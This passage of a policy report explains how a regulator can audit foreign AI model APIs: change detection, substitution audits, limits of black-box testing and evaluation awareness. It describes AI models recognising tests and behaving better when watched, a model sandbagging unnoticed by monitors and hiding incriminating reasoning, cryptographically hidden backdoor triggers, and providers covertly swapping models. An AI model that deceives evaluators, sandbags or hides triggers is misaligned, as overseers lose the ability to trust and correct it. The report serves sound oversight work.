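To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by retraining them for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

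| Method | AUC on TinyChange (95% interval) | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for an auditor who sends each prompt once an hour, so collecting two sets of ten responses to compare takes most of a day. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form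 of retraining that changes the model very slightly.

The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. An S of 1.0 means the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so this rule ignores many smaller changes that the method could have detected.

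Most of the 37 changes are unconfirmed. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that a provider will keep serving it in the same form.

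The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for safeguard tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year.

### Border inputs

Many services do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these services called Black-Box Border Input Tracking, which uses only the first token of each reply. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

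The method works because of how services choose tokens. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the service converts the scores to probabilities

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At a low temperature, almost all the probability goes to the highest score. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by Δ, the leader's probability is σ(Δ/τ), where σ is the logistic function.

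Suppose the two tokens are tied, so each appears half the time, and an update then moves their scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the regulator would need over 600,000 requests before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 73%, and at 0.001 it rises above 99.99%.

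More generally, if an update moves the scores apart by a small amount d, the squared ratio of signal to noise in one request is

p(1 − p)d²/τ².

At a tie, p(1 − p) equals one quarter, so the ratio is d²/4τ² and grows without limit as the temperature τ approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, by Δ, then p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/τ). This is faster than 1/τ² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. At low temperature, a border input is therefore extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, while an ordinary prompt is nearly useless for finding them. The researchers prove this for any number of tied tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

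Exact ties between scores are common in practice, probably because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate slightly from one request to the next. In theory they should never occur, because scores can take any value.

In the algorithm's initial stage, the auditor sends many short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely, both will appear within three tries 75% of the time. For most of the services, this search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then samples each chosen prompt repeatedly (50 times in the researchers' tests) and records which tokens it produces. In the monitoring stage, the auditor sends the same prompts a few more times and compares the tokens. The simplest test raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two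 sets of samples.

If k tokens are tied and the auditor takes n₁ samples at first and n₂ later, the chance of a false alarm on an unchanged model is at most

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ¹ + k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ².

The chance of missing a real change is at most p₁ⁿ¹ × p₂ⁿ², where p₁ is the share of the originally tied tokens that are still tied after the change, and p₂ is the share of the tokens tied after the change that were also tied before it. If a two-way tie collapses to one of its tokens, p₁ is one half and p₂ is 1. With 50 reference samples (n₁ = 50), the chance of missing this change is at most 1 in 2⁵⁰, which is negligible.

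False alarms are the main problem. With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and 3 later ones, the bound on the false alarm rate is 2 × (½)⁵⁰ + 2 × (½)³, or about 25%. Three later samples from an intact tie will all be the same token one time in four, like three fair coin tosses landing the same way, and the test then wrongly reports that the tie has collapsed. Ten later samples would reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.2%, but would more than triple the cost of monitoring.

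The researchers instead use five prompts with three samples each and average the results. For each prompt, they compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. If the reference is an even split and the tie is intact, this distance is 1/6 when the three new samples split two to one, and 1/2 when all three match. With five intact ties, the average reaches 1/2 only if all three samples match on every prompt, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 checks. An auditor that raised an alarm whenever any one of the five prompts looked collapsed would raise a false alarm in 76% of such checks.

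On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67. Using border inputs costs more than log-probability tracking because the auditor sends 15 requests an hour instead of one, but it works on services that return only text.

The researchers then searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of them. For their monitoring study, they selected 53 endpoints with usable prompts from an earlier list of 93. They checked these once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

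The public changelog of the provider Together AI independently confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a model made by the French company Mistral to a larger model. Two more of the eight may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. But the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate does not show that changes are becoming more common.

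### Checking continuously

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is acceptable for a single comparison, but a regulator that ran it every hour on an unchanged model would get about 438 false alarms a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as the problem of detecting a change that happens at an unknown time. The auditor keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the auditor notices a real change.

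*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values to test whether a model has changed. An e-value measures the evidence of a change and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The regulator can multiply the e-values from successive batches of new data, and if the model stays the same, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however long the monitoring lasts. The regulator can therefore check the result every day and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm. The method also uses natural prompts instead of single letters, which makes its requests look more like ordinary traffic.

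### Substitution audits

All this monitoring compares a service with its own past, so it cannot show that the service was running the promised model on the first day. An auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to check that.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a service is running the same model as the auditor's own copy. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to the copy 100 times. Every reply is scored by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens the reply's words tend to fall, and the service's score is then ranked among the copy's 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from the 100 prompts should be spread evenly, which the auditor checks with a standard test of uniformity.

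This test was good at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training. Its statistical power, averaged over every possible share of affected replies from none to all, was between 0.86 and 0.90. It detected 4-bit quantisation less reliably (0.39 to 0.64), and for two of the three models it almost never detected 8-bit quantisation. Its main advantage is that it is hard for a provider to notice, because the provider sees only 100 different, ordinary questions.

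Honest providers can still fail such a test, because they may run the right model with a different temperature, a penalty on repeated words or a default system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, try to separate these legitimate choices from fraud. They use the trusted copy to measure how surprising each reply is. If sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is its expected value and vₜ is its variance, the reply's score is

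z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ vₜ).

A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its replies together, so the auditor picks the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. Individual replies from a substitute model still stand out after this adjustment, so the auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares that count with the highest number it would expect from any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

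The audit wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of catching, with 200 requests, a provider that secretly sent 10% of its traffic to another model. It did worst with the closest substitute, the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long replies, the audit caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. This gap matters to an overseer because a provider could plausibly switch between neighbouring versions without disclosing it.

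The verdict also depends on which configurations count as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of that set, their audit flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time in one setting. When they calibrated the rank test and model equality testing to tolerate the same range of configurations, neither could detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

A foreign regulator cannot run these audits on a closed model because it has no copy, but it can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services claiming to resell well-known models. One service's replies, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. A match would have shown only that the two services behaved alike on those questions.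 A signed statement from the server's hardware about the model it is running would be stronger evidence, but the company that runs the server has to provide it.

### How well this works on closed frontier models

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on small or cheap models. TinyChange uses models with at most 9 billion weights, and the border-input search excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. The methods are therefore mostly untested on the most capable closed models, which an importing state has the most reason to monitor.

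| Method | What the service must allow | What the overseer must have | Use on a closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Repeated sampling of one prompt | Earlier replies | Possible, but weak on small changes |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | Earlier log probabilities | Only if the developer returns them |
| Border inputs | Very low temperature and a visible first token | Earlier samples | Difficult if the reasoning is hidden |
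| Rank test and API-TAIL | Ordinary replies | The model's weights | Only with help from someone who holds the weights |

Log probabilities are often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned up to 20 per token in March 2025, while Anthropic returned none. Providers can also cut off access. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked one-token requests there, but OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

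Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle for border inputs. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens before its visible answer, and the first token of the answer depends on all of them. The border-input search worked on some reasoning models by using the first word of the reasoning. It failed on OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock, where the reasoning was hidden. Anthropic gives customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, so the same problem arises unless the customer can turn reasoning off.

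Mei and colleagues also found that several endpoints ignore the temperature setting. If a service fixes the temperature at 1, a border input is no longer especially sensitive, and the regulator again needs hundreds of thousands of requests. A temperature of exactly zero can also be unreliable, because many endpoints behaved differently at zero than just above it.

A provider may also recognise the audit. A single "x" sent every hour is easy to spot, as is a well-known benchmark question. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could send such requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. It could also mix the two models at random, which weakens any test that compares distributions. Chauvin and colleagues think providers would hesitate, because treating audit requests differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would hurt their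 reputation more than an undisclosed update. That is plausible for a large company with many customers, but a regulator should not rely on it. The regulator can rotate its prompts, take some from real use and send them through ordinary accounts.

Even a perfect test of the main model could miss changes to the safeguards around it. A prompt such as the letter "x" does not trigger a classifier for biological or cyber harm. When Anthropic made the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 stricter in the summer of 2026, tracking with such a prompt would probably have shown no change if the model itself stayed the same. A regulator that cares about safeguards should therefore also regularly send a fixed set of sensitive requests and record how often the service refuses them or passes them to another model.

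For most closed frontier models, a realistic monitoring programme would send a few dozen natural prompts several times a day through each route that the country's users take, plus the sensitive requests. It would add log probabilities or border inputs where the service permits them. This programme would be less sensitive than the methods with the best results on TinyChange, but it would detect if one model were replaced by a very different one.

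### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but not why or whether the model has become more dangerous. In the log-probability study, the tokens on one endpoint changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a trivial change in how the service splits text into tokens. An alarm could also come from a change of chips that has no effect on safety, or from an update that makes the model safer.

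The regulator should first collect new samples from another account and, if possible, another region, to rule out a chance result. It should check which model the service names in its replies, in case a filter has diverted the requests, and look for an announcement of a change. Then it can ask the developer what changed and when. The experience with Lambda and Nebius suggests that a voluntary request may get no useful answer, which is a reason to require disclosure of changes in procurement contracts.

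While it waits, the regulator can run a short retest that repeats a sample of the capability tasks and sensitive requests from the original evaluation under the same conditions. As in the comparison of announced and ordinary accounts, about 880 sensitive requests on each side would be enough. The comparison is only possible if the regulator saved the original replies, because it cannot query a closed model after the developer has replaced it.

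If the short retest shows a meaningful difference, the regulator should stop relying on the old results and repeat the full evaluation. If the change could affect patients, the health ministry may want to suspend the uses most at risk in the meantime. If the retest shows no difference, the regulator can keep the old results and add a note recording the change and how large a difference the retest could have missed.

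In either case, the regulator needs a new baseline for monitoring. Border inputs for one model are almost unrelated to those for another, so the regulator has to search for them again after a replacement. This search is the cheapest part of the process, at an average of $0.0045 per endpoint in the 2026 study.

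## What outside testing cannot show

The regulator in Kigali could test carefully, see no sign of a change for months and still miss a dangerous behaviour. The behaviour may be so rare that no test prompt triggers it, or the model may behave better when it detects a test. If a test does produce a harmful reply, the regulator still has to work out why.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and a share e of prompts contains it. One random prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − e, so the chance that m independent random prompts hit it at least once is

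1 − (1 − e)ᵐ.

If e is one in a million and the regulator sends 100,000 prompts, the chance of finding the trigger is about 9.5%. The trigger would come up about once a day in a country that sends the service a million requests a day. By the arithmetic behind the 3/n bound, the regulator would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take almost a year at one prompt every ten seconds.

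The formula applies only to random testing. A regulator that suspects a particular trigger, such as a ministry's name, can put it in every prompt and find out in an afternoon whether it works, but triggers that nobody thinks to try are difficult to find.

A trigger can also be much rarer in the tests than in real use, even if no one is hiding anything. If a model is unsafe in Kinyarwanda and nearly all the regulator's test prompts are in English, a failure that clinics see every day will look extremely rare.

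### The formal limits

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026), a preprint, derives a mathematical limit from this mismatch. It describes a model that replies to a prompt x with g(x, z(x)). The tester never sees z(x), which is 1 if the prompt contains a trigger and 0 if it does not. When z(x) is 0, the replies are identical to those of a safe model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
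|---|---|
| m | Number of test prompts |
| ε | The most that triggers can make up of the test prompts, as a share |
| δ | The least that triggers can make up of the prompts in real use, as a share |
| ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | Average harm, from 0 to 1, of an ordinary reply and of a triggered one |
| L | The difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ |

If triggers make up a share p of real prompts, the risk in real use is pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀. The tester has to estimate this number from the replies to its test prompts. If it draws those prompts at random from a fixed test distribution, then whatever method it uses, its expected error in the worst case is at least

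(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on triggers, so that their risks differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the test prompts contains a trigger, and the tester sees the same evidence whichever model it is testing. Its estimate must then be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the two models, and there is an even chance that it is testing that model. Multiplying the 1/2 in the error by the 1/2 chance gives the factor of 1/4 in the formula.

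Suppose a trigger appears in one in ten real prompts but only one in a million test prompts, and that triggered replies are always harmful and other replies never are (so L is 1). If the true rate of harm is either zero or 10%, the expected error after 100,000 tests is still at least 2.3 percentage points.

A cleverer tester would choose each prompt in light of the earlier replies. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible prompts with a hash function, which gives each prompt a number that looks random. No reply then hints at where to look next. Each new prompt has a chance ε of containing a trigger, m prompts together have a chance of at most mε, and the worst-case error is at least

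(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, the bound is only about 0.0000002, or roughly one harmful reply every four or five days in a country that sends a million requests a day. It is so small because a scattered trigger is as rare in real use as in the tests. The result proves that cleverly chosen questions are no better than random ones at finding such a trigger, but it does not prove that a common harm can stay hidden from a clever tester.

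Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a harm that is common in use but practically impossible to find in tests. The construction relies on a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, x and a code π, and the harmful behaviour appears only if f(π) = x. Someone with the key can compute the right code for any x, so they can trigger the behaviour with every request. A tester without the key has to guess, and if the codes are n bits long, each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A foreign supplier or its government could use this as a secret switch in a model that a state imports, and ordinary users would never trigger it.

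The argument fails if the tester can compute f, because the tester could then choose any code π and calculate the matching x. This is a reason to want access to the weights, since a model that checks the code must contain f in some form, but the tester would still have to find it among billions of numbers.

### What the proofs assume

These are worst cases, in which Srivastava constructs the unsafe models on purpose and does not claim that ordinary training produces them. The proofs also require the unsafe model to match the safe one perfectly on every prompt without a trigger. Real models probably don't match so exactly. When Gao and colleagues retrained models on code, the models' continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed, but the researchers could notice this only because they had the original model for comparison.

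The result for random testing is the most relevant to a regulator because it does not assume that anyone is acting in bad faith. It applies whenever test prompts differ from real prompts in a way that affects safety, as in the Kinyarwanda example.

Srivastava's fourth result is more hopeful. If the tester has a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether z is 0 or 1, it can estimate the risk with

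m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

real prompts and as many test prompts. Here ε_R is the error the tester will tolerate, and η is the chance it accepts of exceeding that error. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, where α₀ is the share of ordinary prompts that the probe labels correctly and α₁ is the share of triggered prompts that it labels correctly. A coin toss has a γ of 0 and a perfect probe has a γ of 1. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt, an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance of exceeding it, m is about 1.5 million.

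This result assumes that the hidden variable leaves a readable signal inside the model and that the tester knows how accurate the probe is. Measuring that accuracy requires examples of triggered prompts, and a tester who has those has already found the trigger. Srivastava's scattered trigger makes this harder because it leaves no cluster in the internal activity for a detector to find.

The other requirement is a sample of real prompts, which the theorems assume a black-box tester lacks. A tester who has real prompts and can score the replies can average the scores without using a probe. By the inequality behind Srivastava's bound, this takes only about 18,000 prompts to reach the same accuracy. The formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes also contains an error. If triggers make up 1% of prompts and the probe is right 90% of the time, the corrected estimate of ℓ₁ recovers only about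 9% of the extra harm L, so the guarantee fails when triggers are rare.

Much of the apparent advantage of looking inside the model therefore comes from having real prompts. A health ministry with good logs already has those prompts, whatever access the developer allows. Logs would not help against a secret switch that nobody has used yet.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates three things that people often treat as one: recognising a test, mentioning it in the reasoning and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without doing either of the others.

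Recognition of tests is the easiest to measure from outside. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two authors from AISI, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the models answered up to five questions, such as whether the person in it seemed to have a real problem to solve. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, here the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families.

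These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a description of normal behaviour, because the researchers asked the question outright. A model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This reasoning assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Developers more often search the reasoning text for remarks about being tested. This gives a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Li and colleagues collect several such figures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found these remarks in up to a third of some runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high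 reasoning effort.

Other tests produced far fewer remarks about being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models hints about people's preferences, and 11 of them made such remarks less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in their instructions and found that such remarks were extremely rare, though the researchers think some models noticed the test and did not mention it. The type of scenario may explain much of the difference. A fictional company that gives an AI system both a motive and an opportunity for blackmail is easier to recognize as a test than a request to fix some code, which could come from anyone.

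The programmer and blogger Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report that comes with a new model), in which Anthropic declines to publish full results from scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of this even when it didn't say so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator also declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

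It is less certain whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments with differing results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding and removing remarks about testing in models' reasoning changed the rate of covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most. *A Model Organism* also describes a model trained to keep such remarks out of its reasoning. After training, the model could still infer from clues in the prompt that it was being tested, almost as well as before. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model did not notice a test.

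Monitoring a model's reasoning text may also be getting less effective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra underperformed on purpose without the monitors noticing, though OpenAI had to instruct it to do so and to avoid detection. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor on the company's tests, but OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of those tests.

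### What this means for a tester abroad

OpenAI's monitors could read Astra's full reasoning. The regulator in Kigali gets at most a summary of Claude's, so it cannot count how often the model remarks on being tested. Its clean results are therefore weaker evidence. If a model recognises a share a of n trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only n(1 − a) trials are informative. With 30,000 clean trials, the regulator could normally rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. If the model recognised 80% of them, only 6,000 would count, and the regulator could rule out only a rate above 1 in 2,000. In practice, the regulator does not know a, which is likely to be highest for the scenarios that matter most. Comparing an announced account with an ordinary one can expose a provider that treats them differently, but it cannot expose a model that recognises the prompts.

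The regulator could apply the method from *EvalDetectBench* to its own tests, since it needs only an API. It would mix transcripts of those tests with real conversations from the ministry's logs and ask the model which are which. The real conversations should come from the same family of models as the one under test, such as the ministry's Claude logs for a test of Claude, because in the study the model that wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores. The regulator would also have to choose questions that suit the model, since using a fixed set lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. An AUC near 0.5 would be reassuring if the model answers honestly. A high AUC would show the regulator which tests to rewrite, but not whether the model behaves differently in them.

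### Why a model gave a reply

The regulator might find that the ministry's software recommends a second test less often for patients from one district. The cause could be the training data, a sentence in the ministry's system prompt, a national guideline in the file, or a filter that cut the answer short. The remedy depends on the cause. The ministry can quickly rewrite its prompt, but only the developer can retrain the model.

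The regulator can change only the name of the district in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the district matters, at least in that prompt. But the regulator can only test the details it thinks to change, and it does not learn how the model gets from the district to the answer.

Asking a model to explain its decisions does not reliably show how it made them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. They also note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. In the European Union, someone harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, but an overseer who sees only the model's outputs would have little means of checking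 whether that explanation is true.

### The dispute over deeper access

Casper and colleagues were the first to make the full case that black-box audits are not enough. Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule out others unless the auditor makes further assumptions. They then explain what each further kind of access adds.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal |
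|---|---|---|
| Grey-box (token probabilities) | See how close an attack came to working and adjust it | Weaknesses that trial and error would reach slowly or not at all |
| White-box (weights and internal activity) | Calculate which changes to a prompt would do most damage, attack the internal activity directly, and study what the model represents | Rare failures, some backdoors, and signs of whether the model has certain knowledge |
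| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model on a few examples | Harmful abilities that safety training suppressed, and how easily they return |
| Documents, data and code | Read the developer's methods and test results, and search the training data | Gaps in earlier tests, poisoned or biased data, and careless decisions |

White-box attacks are stronger because the auditor can use gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would alter the output. The auditor can then search towards a failure instead of guessing. This search often ends at strings of text that look like nonsense and that a human tester would almost never type, which makes it directly relevant to finding the rare triggers that random prompts miss.

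A model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of flattery, where a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect examples of answers that do not seem to change. If a classifier trained on the model's internal activity cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model has probably not kept information about the user's politics and is less likely to be using it.

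Outsiders can get some of this strength. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by building them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. The regulator could do the same with a downloaded model, although it would learn little from an attack that failed to transfer.

In the same year, Cen and Alur argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and they listed four advantages. Such access exposes no trade secrets or private data. It lets the auditor try situations that have not happened yet. The same test works on any model, even after the developer changes the design, and requires little technical expertise. The test is also cheap to repeat. These are considerable benefits for an importing state, because it can use one set of tests to compare an American supplier with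 a Chinese one without either government's cooperation.

As part of the fourth advantage, Cen and Alur claimed that the results of a black-box test are guaranteed to match an AI system's behaviour in practice. They contrasted AI systems with human recruiters, who can hide their real preferences when they know that an auditor is watching. The claim now looks doubtful, because a model that can recognise a test and act on it can also hide how it behaves in practice.

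The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests have blind spots and would add further access where a particular audit needs it. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box attacks are useful and want deeper access where the stakes justify more scrutiny. They differ on what the usual audit needs, because they have different harms in mind. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on bias in hiring software, where the auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. The harm is in the outputs themselves, which are common enough to count. Casper and colleagues worry about backdoors, deception and dormant abilities, where ordinary outputs may contain no trace of the problem. A regulator can decide which kind of audit to ask for by considering whether the harm would show in ordinary outputs, though getting white-box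 access from a foreign developer is a separate problem.

### What looking inside has found so far

Newer experiments give some support to Casper and colleagues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes one by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then used steering, a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity, to make it behave during the test as it did with real users. A black-box tester would have seen only the test behaviour. The result is convincing because the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model themselves and so knew what it was.

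With commercial models, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic repeated behavioural audits, deception tests and a biology test on Claude Opus 4.6 while suppressing its internal signals of test awareness. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the company's results for Mythos Preview. Internal signals suggested that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in about 29% of the audit scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed those signals, the model cooperated more with misuse, so the ordinary tests may have made it look safer than it was. But suppressing the signals can also disturb a model in other ways, which may explain some of the increase. Even with the signals suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

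The same experiment had little effect on deception or power-seeking. There may have been nothing to uncover, or the steering may not have completely removed the model's awareness. Readers cannot tell which from the published summary.

Measurements of test awareness can also disagree. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more remarks about testing in that model's reasoning than in Mythos Preview's, while data from Petri, the company's automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic concluded that Petri's result was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company still underestimates the model's awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

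Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that researchers could thoroughly explain a network's inner workings only for simple tasks. Even an auditor with the weights can therefore miss things, and a regulator that relies on one needs to know how often. To find out, the regulator could follow Hua and colleagues and have someone other than the auditor plant a hidden behaviour in a copy of the model, then see whether the auditor finds it.

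## Recording use and harm inside the importing country

When a foreign model answers a clinician, acts on a government website or harms a patient, some record usually stays in the importing country, where authorities can collect it without the developer's help. These records also contain real prompts, which outside testers rarely have.

### Records within reach

An organisation can send all its requests to outside models through its own server, called a gateway, and keep a log of the full text of every prompt and reply. This log is the best record of ordinary use, but it covers only traffic through the gateway. It misses a nurse pasting a patient's notes into a chatbot on her own phone, and purchased software whose vendor calls a model from the vendor's servers. The organisation's firewall can show that a work computer contacted OpenAI or DeepSeek and how much data it sent, but encryption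 normally hides the text.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, also leave traces on the systems they use. If a ministry's own agent updates a patient's file, the database can record the change. The agent needs its own login, or its changes will look like a clinician's. If someone else's agent visits a government website, the website's operator holds the log, which typically lists the time, the network address, the page requested and whether the server refused the request. The log can reveal a break-in, but not who gave the agent its task or even whether the visitor was an agent.

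Clinics, ministries and ombudsmen keep records of complaints, which can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. But people rarely complain about software they don't know about, and a patient wrongly told that she needs no second test has no reason to complain until she falls ill. Victims of crime report to the police, their bank or a national cybersecurity centre. Their reports can reveal misuse that doesn't pass through a monitored gateway, such as fraud planned with a foreign model. Victims rarely know which model was used, and the police may have to ask the developers.

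All these records contain personal data, which limits how they can be used. Prompts from a clinic contain health details, which Rwanda's 2021 data protection law treats as sensitive. European law often treats network addresses as personal data. Complaints name relatives and staff who never agreed to be named, and police files are confidential during an investigation. A full log is also one more store of private information to protect, so an agency that often handles data breaches late has good reason to keep less. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance, handled only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

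A ministry can replace names with case numbers, store the key linking them separately, delete the full text after a fixed period and record who reads it. However, deleting details also removes evidence. For example, if the ministry removes patients' districts from the log, the regulator can no longer use it to check whether the software treats some districts worse than others.

### One ministry's log

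Suppose Rwanda's health ministry routes its screening software's requests through a gateway. For each request, the gateway records the time, case number, endpoint, region, model name in the reply, and version of the ministry's system prompt. It also stores the full prompt with any attached documents, the reply, any block or fallback, each tool call with its result, and the clinician's decision. It keeps the request number that the service returns so the developer can find its matching record.

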